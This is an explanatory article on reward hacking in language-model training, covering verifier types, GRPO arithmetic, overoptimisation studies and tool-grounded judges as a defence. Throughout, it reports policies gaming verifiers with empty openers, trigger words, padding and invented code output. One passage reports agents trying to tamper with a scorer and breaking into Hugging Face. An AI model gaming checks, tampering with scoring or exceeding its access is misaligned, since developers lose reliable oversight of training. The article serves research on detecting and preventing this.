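# Reward hacking through a reward model's blind spots, and tool-grounded verification as a defence

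## Background on reward models, judges and tools

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring what it does. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts an old example from a racing game, in which a system steering a boat learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Language models can fail in the same way, though it is harder to spot. Developers have a model write answers, score them automatically, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If confident nonsense gets high scores, the model becomes more likely to produce it.

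The scorer is often a second language model, which relies only on the text it is given and what it learned in its own training. One proposed defence lets it use tools before it gives a verdict, such as a search engine to check facts and a calculator or code interpreter to check counts and arithmetic. Which problems this can fix depends on how the first model's training uses the score.

### The training loop

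The policy is the model being trained, and the verifier is whatever scores its answers. Each turn of the training loop starts with a prompt from a dataset. The policy writes an answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The verifier returns a number as the score. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable.

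The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the method differs from reinforcement learning in games and robotics. The model's answer does not affect which prompt comes next. The score usually covers the whole answer, so a long reply with one false sentence still gets a single number. The developers also create the reward, whereas in a classical problem it is a fixed part of the environment. Lambert calls this reward a proxy at best for what the developers want.

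Left alone, the loop pushes the policy wherever the score keeps rising. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single answer, training maximises

reward − β × log(probability under the current policy ÷ probability under the starting model)

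where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start has a log ratio of about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 it loses 0.23 from its reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, added this penalty expressly to limit over-optimisation of their reward model. It is a blunt instrument. It charges for every departure from the starting model, including the ones that the developers were hoping for.

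Much recent work computes the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, usually trains an extra network to estimate the policy's expected reward. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that this network is commonly about as large as the policy. GRPO does not use this network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

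Suppose the verifier gives 1 to two of the group's eight answers and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the accepted answers and lowers that of the rest, while a cap on each step and the KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. If all eight answers had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the reward on that prompt. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the right one, and thousands of further updates can make the policy repeat that error regularly.

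### Kinds of verifier

A reward model is a language model refitted to output a single number. It usually learns from comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model scores both answers of a pair, and its training minimises the pairwise ranking loss:

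loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. When the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

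The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. A reward model's scale therefore has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to shift theirs so that the example answers their contractors had written averaged 0. A high score indicates only that people would probably prefer the answer to one with a lower score, not that the answer is correct.

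The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted which answer labelers preferred 72.4% of the time for labelers whose judgements were in the training data, and 69.6% of the time for other labelers. Some of the errors presumably come from people disagreeing with one another. But the loss also gives a reward model no way to distinguish the reason for a preference from features that tend to accompany it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), mentions an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as features that regularly won human approval and that training can therefore exploit.

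Other reward models learn from labels instead of comparisons. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which are trained on solutions marked right or wrong as a whole, and process reward models, which are trained on solutions with each step marked. Once trained, all of these models score an answer using only the prompt, the answer and their learned parameters, so a false date in an otherwise fluent paragraph looks much like a true one.

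A judge is a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict, which the training program converts into a reward. It can reason at length before deciding, and a developer can change its instructions without collecting new comparisons. But it has no better evidence than the reward model does. Wang and colleagues add that using a judge shifts the training target from people's preferences to one model's approximation of them, including that model's biases.

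Some judges use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted total. This breaks a vague question ("is this a good answer?") into smaller ones and lets a reader see which mark was wrong, but each mark still depends on one model's reading of a text.

A checker is a fixed program that might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution, or run a piece of code against a suite of tests. It therefore has an answer key or the result of an actual run, which reward models and judges lack. But it suits fewer kinds of task. Yang and colleagues observe that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions often have several good outcomes, which leaves a checker with no single answer to match. Even in mathematics, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives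 full marks to a lucky guess with invented working, a weakness that Wang and colleagues stress.

### Reward hacking and blind spots

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in 2022. They start from two reward functions, the proxy used in training and the true reward that the designers care about. The pair is hackable if changing from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

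Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because no plan can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2) but lower on the true reward. It is not obvious in advance that leaving two rooms out of the proxy makes it hackable when leaving out one does not.

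Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in exactly the same order. Practically no reward that anyone would train on meets that condition. The theorem shows that hacking is possible, but not that a given training run will find the bad policy, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative.

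Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think the condition is too strict to separate a reasonable proxy from a hopeless one. They define hacking relative to a base policy, which for a language model is the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars can help the flow. With ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed seems a reasonable proxy. But optimising for speed breaks the correlation, and the true reward ends up lower than it started.

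This version also gives a reason for staying near the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that maximising the proxy minus a suitable penalty for distance from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a better-correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. Their analysis supports using the chi-squared divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. Chi-squared penalises the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, while KL penalises the logarithm of that ratio. In their experiments, chi-squared prevented hacking more reliably than KL.

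Their threshold is a little lenient for someone training a language model. If the proxy reward doubles and the answers get no better, the policy has not fallen below its base, but it has clearly learned something, and probably not what the developers wanted. The looser definition, with "stalls or falls", covers this case. Applying either definition requires a reference reward, a more trustworthy score (from human experts, say) that developers use to evaluate the policy but not to train it. Without one, developers can't tell a hacked run from a successful one, because the proxy reward rises in both.

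A blind spot is a recognisable kind of output that a verifier consistently scores too highly. The consistency is harmful because the policy can learn to reproduce whatever earns the undeserved score. For example, it can learn to write "clearly" if a judge accepts almost any proof containing that word, whereas it can learn little from a judge that misreads one answer in twenty with no pattern to the mistakes. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that blind spots arise from compression, because a verifier maps many different answers to the same score. A valid argument and a fabricated one may then tie, and training would drift towards whichever is easier to produce. This is a plausible explanation of why blind spots exist, but it doesn't help much in predicting which ones a particular judge has.

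In the cases so far, the scorer ran as its designers intended but judged badly. A policy that can act on a computer can also get a high score by interfering with the scoring machinery, whether by rewriting the tests, editing the logs or altering the stored reward. This is usually called reward tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, describes a case that mixes the two. According to the report, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July 2026 looked for ways to fool or tamper with its automated scorer, and their break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, seemed aimed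 mainly at learning how the scorer worked rather than at stealing the answers. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different fixes. Giving a judge a search engine may improve its verdicts, but it doesn't stop a policy from editing the logs.

### Tool-grounded verification

In tool-grounded verification, the verifier's verdict depends on what a tool returns, such as a page of search results or the output of a program. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses word counting as a small example to introduce TIR-Judge, a judge that can write and run Python code.

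Suppose a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words on the beauty and uses of eucalyptus trees. A judge that only reads the poem says it has 392 words and passes it, although no program counted them. A judge with an interpreter checks each requirement in turn. It confirms by reading that the poem is in verse and is about eucalyptus trees and their uses. To check the length, it writes a short program that contains the poem, splits it at spaces and line breaks, and prints the number of pieces. The interpreter returns 321, so the poem is 29 words short and fails.

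Of those three findings, only the count is grounded. The judge still marks form and topic by reading. The program counts the words in the copy of the poem that the judge gave it, and treats a hyphenated compound as one word. If the judge drops a stanza while copying, the program will count the copy correctly, but the total will be wrong for the original poem.

We can test whether a verdict is grounded by changing what the tool returned and seeing whether the verdict changes with it. The poem should have passed if the interpreter had printed 360, but a judge that runs the program, gets 321 and passes the poem anyway has not grounded its verdict, even though it used a tool. Giving a judge access to a tool doesn't ensure grounding either. When Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge, they gave it full credit on safety and general-helpfulness prompts only if it reached its verdict without calling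 a tool, so on those prompts it should behave like any other judge that only reads the response.

The test also shows why a policy that uses tools does not necessarily have a grounded reward. A policy might search the web before it answers, while a reward model scores only the finished text. The search results may have shaped the answer, but the reward model does not check them, so the same text would have received the same score if the policy had invented its sources. A policy with no tools can still have a grounded reward if, for example, it writes a function from memory and a checker runs that function against a set of tests, because the reward then depends entirely on what happens when the code runs.

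A judge with tools can be tested for accuracy and for resistance under training. Accuracy is how often the judge reaches the right verdict on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, which Xu and colleagues measured for TIR-Judge on seven public benchmarks. Resistance is whether the quality of a policy's answers also rises when the policy spends thousands of updates raising its score from that judge, or whether the policy finds answers that the judge still wrongly accepts. Accuracy on a fixed set doesn't show how resistant the judge is, because a policy's answers change in response to the judge during training.

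Counting words with a program stops the judge from mistaking 321 words for 392. This should improve its accuracy on any fixed collection of poems, but may not make it a reliable reward for training. A policy trained against the judge might learn to write longer poems, or it might learn to repeat the last stanza until the count reaches 350. The program would count the repeated words correctly, so the padding would be rewarded unless the judge marked it down when assessing form and topic.

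## How training amplifies a verifier's errors

A policy gains from padding a poem only if the judge reliably overlooks the padding. To see why, compare two judges that accept every right answer and some wrong ones. The noisy judge accepts 5% of bad answers at random, so an answer that fails now might pass on a second reading. The judge with a blind spot always accepts one kind of bad answer, say a proof ending "the rest follows by symmetry", and rejects all others. That kind makes up 5% of the policy's outputs. The two judges look about equally good on a fixed set of that policy's answers.

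In a crude form of training, each round's policy would copy the answers that the judge accepted in the round before. Suppose the policy starts out right 1% of the time on a hard problem. The noisy judge accepts every right answer and a twentieth of the wrong ones, so about 6% of the policy's answers pass, and right answers make up 17% of the next round's output. That share rises to 80% a round later and 99% the round after that.

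The judge with a blind spot also passes 6% of answers at first, and right answers also rise to 17%, but then they stay there. The other 83% now appeal to symmetry, and the judge accepts every answer, so further copying changes nothing. If the policy had never found the right answer, all its answers would appeal to symmetry after one round. Real training doesn't copy answers in fixed proportions. A policy also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a trick that earns reward on hard problems can spread to problems the policy used to solve.

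### Reward-model overoptimisation

The best-known measurements of this process predate most work on accept-or-reject verifiers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens to answers as a policy is optimised harder against a flawed reward model. Having people rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

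They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy itself doesn't change: it writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The alternative was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both coefficients differ by method and by proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more gradually. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, since it did not produce a higher gold score at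 a given distance.

Later experiments reproduced this rise and fall in some runs but not in others. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. In one run, the reward came from a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. The trained model's score when the tests were run peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found some runs in which the true score levelled off without falling and others in which it dropped almost to zero. Gao and colleagues' curves describe learned reward models with continuous scores, so they won't necessarily fit every verifier.

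### What a wrongly accepted answer earns under GRPO

With a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, the size of the push towards an error follows from a short calculation. Let the verifier accept a share q of a group of eight answers. The group's mean reward is then q, an accepted answer lies 1 − q above it, and the eight squared distances from the mean add up to 8q(1 − q). The earlier example with two accepted answers divided this sum by eight to get the variance. Some training programs, including the one that Plesner and colleagues describe, divide by seven instead, the usual correction for a small sample. That gives

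advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

| Answers accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

In a group of eight answers, a wrongly accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one to pass, and 0.54 if it is one of six. Few answers pass on hard prompts, so a single wrong acceptance moves the policy most where the policy is weakest and where few right answers compete with the error. If the verifier had rejected all eight answers, the policy would have learned nothing from that prompt, but with one wrong acceptance it learns only the error. If the group also contains one right answer, the error reduces that answer's advantage from 2.47 to 1.62.

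Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. It gives an accepted answer 1 − q, which is 0.875 when one answer passes and 0.25 when six do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cite an idealised proof that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting model. They point out that the proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so it also applies when "success" means fooling the verifier.

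The bottom row of the table shows a policy that has learned a trick that always works. All eight answers pass, so every advantage is zero, even for the right answers. Training on these answers then neither discourages the trick nor improves the policy at the task.

### When random errors are tolerable

Here, an error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference, 1 − a − b, is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's accuracy. Subtracting the group's mean removes the undeserved reward that wrong answers share on average, leaving the correct learning signal scaled by J. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale further.) The noisy judge from the opening example has a J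 of 0.95, so it slows learning only slightly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average than right ones.

Plesner and colleagues tested how much of this noise a policy can tolerate. They used basic Python problems with three tests each and, with probability p, inverted every result for a group of 16 answers. Inverting a group turns each advantage into its negative, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 0.2, it has the correct sign and 60% of the correct size. The clean runs scored 0.890 late in training. Runs with 5% to 20% noise scored within one percentage point of that, and runs with 30% noise were within about two. At 40% noise, the best scores fell by eight points.

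This is good evidence for tolerance of noise, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. At 20% noise the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set has only 90 problems. Whole-group inversion is also a mild kind of noise, because it can only reverse the order of all the answers in a group at once. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual answers at a 10% rate, the best score dropped from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. They also drew new noise each time a prompt came up, and they say that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

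Gupta and Joshi collect results that vary even more. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was 0.4 and the noise should only have slowed learning. Some models may therefore tolerate random noise that makes others collapse, and J alone doesn't predict which will.

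### When errors follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues altered a checker so that it wrongly accepted or rejected answers with a chosen feature. They trained two models against it on long sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and then tested both on 500 new sums. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right on a single attempt.

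| What the checker did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B, % right | OLMo3-7B, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected right answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
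| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, Qwen's score fell by about three points, but wrongly accepting one particular word left the model far worse than before training. Wrongly rejecting a format did little harm because the models could switch to another. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic.

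The two trigger words did very different damage because of what the policies wrote along with them. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote something like Python code and then invented the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of all the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that the trigger tends to accompany right answers. They trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers and had a negative conditional advantage. The policy trained with this trigger ended up repeating the prompt, with a true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but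 appeared in only 5.9% of answers. With this trigger, the policy learned to solve the sums without using the phrase, and its true reward reached 0.89. "To the result" was common and tended to accompany right answers, and the true reward of its policy stalled at 0.68.

How often the model produces the wrongly accepted answer before training therefore matters as well as the error itself, which is why exposure is used as a predictor. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" trained as though the checker had no fault. It also matters how consistently the checker makes the error. When it accepted "python" only half the time, the policies didn't exploit the error at all.

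A checker's error rate doesn't show any of this. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept only those above or only those below. The new checker started out with strictly fewer errors, yet training against it went worse, especially for OLMo. Accepting near misses on both sides had at least pulled the policy towards the right number, whereas accepting them on only one side seems to have taught it to overshoot or undershoot.

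These findings are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues. An imperfect verifier is good enough when it would make different mistakes on a second reading, J stays well above zero and the training setup is stable. Its error rate is not a useful guide when the policy can produce the trigger, the verifier almost always accepts it, and producing it is easier than answering correctly. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text does not make random errors in this sense, although some of its mistakes may follow a pattern too complex for a policy to learn. Egashira and colleagues found something similar with a checker that accepted wrong answers only within a narrow range of lengths. Their policies mostly failed to target that range, and the errors only slowed training.

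Ordinary judges have also produced severe cases. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted that opening even though no answer followed. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But some policies never exploit a verifier's false positives. A study of leaky unit tests found that they inflated the training reward by about eight points and hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems.

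### Optimistic verifiers under an exact reference reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies errors of the kinds that developers make, whereas Egashira and colleagues planted theirs by keyword. Its task also has an exact reference reward, so the researchers didn't have to trust a second model as Gao and colleagues did. The policy has to explain why a software gate allowed or blocked an AI agent's request. The gate decides from ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. These combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can check them all and list which features settle each decision.

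The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation cites. Suppose an explanation cites eight features, including the three that settle the decision. Recall is perfect, precision is 0.375, and the combined score is about 0.55. One of the degraded verifiers, the sufficiency proxy, checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. It would give this explanation full marks, because a sufficient explanation stays sufficient when features are added.

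Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier, starting from a true score of 0.731. With the exact reward, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905. With the sufficiency proxy, the true score fell to 0.667 in one run, even though the proxy score was 0.940, and to 0.639 in the other. The explanations did not get longer, but the average number of features they cited rose from five or six to between seven and nine. A verifier that measured recall without precision led to the same padding with extra features. When the verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, nearly every answer passed immediately, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal, and the true score drifted down to 0.714.

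Random noise was harmful here. One verifier had a 15% chance of misreading whether each feature was cited, and the true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648, about as low as with padding. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Plesner and colleagues for the view that random noise is benign up to 15%, but Plesner and colleagues decline to set a general threshold. The two rates also aren't comparable, since 15% noise on each of ten features corrupts about 80% of explanations. A developer would have had more warning from the noisy verifier, which reported a score below the true one, than from the sufficiency proxy, which reported near-perfect results for a policy that had got worse.

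Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two, which they call its selection error. The sufficiency proxy had a selection error of 21%, and the verifier that checked only the decision had one of 50%, the same as chance. In their first set of runs, the loss of true score was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that carried any signal. For the same product, the loss was 2.3 times as large for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too highly on average, as for pessimistic ones. A language-model judge with a low selection error did no measurable harm in its single run, although the team had informally expected the policy to hack it.

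They then repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. All ten new runs against the sufficiency proxy ended below the matching runs with the exact reward, seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the gap. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit, by a factor of 3.2 with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The effect's direction looks dependable for this task, but not its size. The audit caught padding because the test texts included padded explanations. A trick missing from those texts would have left the selection error unchanged.

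### When wrong answers take over the accepted ones

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when reward can rise while correctness falls in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, and track the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 60%, the reward goes up by half, but the proportion of all answers that are right drops from 42% to 36%. In general, correctness falls when the fraction of accepted answers that are right shrinks by a larger factor than acceptance grows.

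In their analysis, two forces drive the hacked share, called hack bias and leakage. Hack bias comes from the accepted errors, which contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so this force strengthens as the share grows. Leakage comes from the right answers. An update that makes right answers more likely relative to rejected ones may increase the likelihood of accepted errors even more, for instance if right answers and accepted errors need the same layout and the errors are otherwise easier to write. Leakage can also shrink the hacked share. In a small simulation, correctness improved throughout when the hacked share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

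Moya and colleagues then tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so the verifier would accept a copied hint. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

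In the crude copying model at the start of this section, two kinds of accepted answer that start out equally common stay equally common. In this experiment, the easier kind took over almost completely. The result shows how strongly training can amplify a hack, but not how readily a policy finds one, because the prompts supplied the hack and the earlier training had taught the model to use it.

Moya and colleagues also prove that better logging would not have helped. For any set of accepted answers, the prompts, answers, rewards and updates would be identical whether all the answers were right or some were wrong, so no monitor using only those records can distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no correction based only on those records, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers.

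Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers for actual correctness. The correction lowers the probability of answers that failed the audit. It leaves out the part of that change that would alter the growth in total acceptance, so the probability taken from wrong answers goes to correct ones. On the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Egashira and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler method, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In both studies a program could supply the correct verdict, whereas a developer who needs a judge usually has no such program.

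## Finding a judge's blind spots before training

A developer without a perfect checker can still test a judge before training against it, by estimating how consistently the judge accepts each kind of bad answer and how often the policy writes answers of that kind. The test covers only the kinds of bad answer the developer thinks to try. The obvious ones to try are those that have fooled other judges.

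### Four kinds of blind spot

Many verifiers reward how an answer looks. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) list length, markdown formatting, certain phrases and emojis among the features that policies exploit. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a fixed reward model, its answers became 36% longer. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, rose from 15.8% to 25.6%. With a statistical correction for length, it rose only from 15.5% to 22.7%, so about a quarter of the gain seems to have come from length. Length is an awkward case because longer answers are often better too.

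Other judges accept answers with no content, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:", and this flaw has ruined training runs.

A judge can also lack the facts it needs to reliably distinguish a false date from a true one. If it also marks down vague answers, a policy can earn more reward by inventing a date than by giving none.

Judges can get arithmetic and counting wrong even when they have all the information they need. The judge that mistook a 321-word poem for a 392-word one had the full text. If the answer key gives 17/24, a judge has to divide to get 0.708 before it can reject 0.718.

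False facts and wrong totals are harder to audit than colons and emojis. A short program can find every answer that consists of a colon, but to find false dates it needs the true ones. A developer can partly avoid this problem by taking answers that experts have confirmed, changing one date or total in each, and counting how often the judge still accepts them. A person or tool still has to check a sample of the policy's own answers to measure how often it makes such errors.

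### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across empty answers when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, only had to decide whether the policy's response matched a correct reference answer it was given. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and became openers such as "Solution" with nothing after them, but the judge kept accepting them.

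They then submitted ten such strings to a range of judges, as answers to questions from five datasets. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers, including the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table compares these acceptances with each judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

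| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average % | Worst string and dataset, % | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 0.70 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B agree with people about equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the empty answers and Master-RM-7B accepted almost none. The agreement scores come from real attempts at the questions, so they don't measure how a judge handles empty answers.

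The averages also hide large differences between strings and between datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet, which accepted 12.4% overall, never accepted a blank space on one set of general questions but accepted it on 57.7% of the secondary-school mathematics problems in MATH. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of olympiad problems but "Solution" on only 0.1%.

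A bigger judge isn't necessarily safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low false-positive rates and agreed well with people, but false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on real attempts agreed with people's little better than chance.

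Zhao and colleagues tried several remedies. In one, the judge reasoned before each of five verdicts, and the majority verdict counted. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's average from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions, but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on primary-school arithmetic. Hiding the question from the same judge cut its rate on arithmetic to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question starts to solve it and then grades its own solution. But on a set of open-ended questions, hiding the question only lowered the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to understand an answer.

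Retraining was more dependable. The team had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Master-RM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture, resisted the ten strings even though none of them appeared in the added data. But most of the improvement probably came from the ordinary examples. An earlier judge, made by training the same starting model on those examples alone, accepted only 1.1% of the empty answers, compared with 12.6% before training. The added sentences made more difference to the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

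### Strict checkers and hackable judges

A checker that compares a response with an answer key would normally reject a colon. Its usual mistake is to reject right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used mathematics checkers on answers that GPT-4o had labelled right or wrong. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and as few as 78% on a hard dataset. A checker may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or 90° with 0.5π radians. The checkers also missed more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. On general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60% of right answers.

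Egashira and colleagues found that wrongful rejections did little harm, because their models could switch to a format that the checker accepted. A policy can't do that without information about how the answer key expresses the answer. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, review the answers that the checker rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the checker alone.

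They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. Among the answers that the checker had rejected, the judge now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Training against the fine-tuned judge still went worse. After about 450 updates the reward jumped, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6%.

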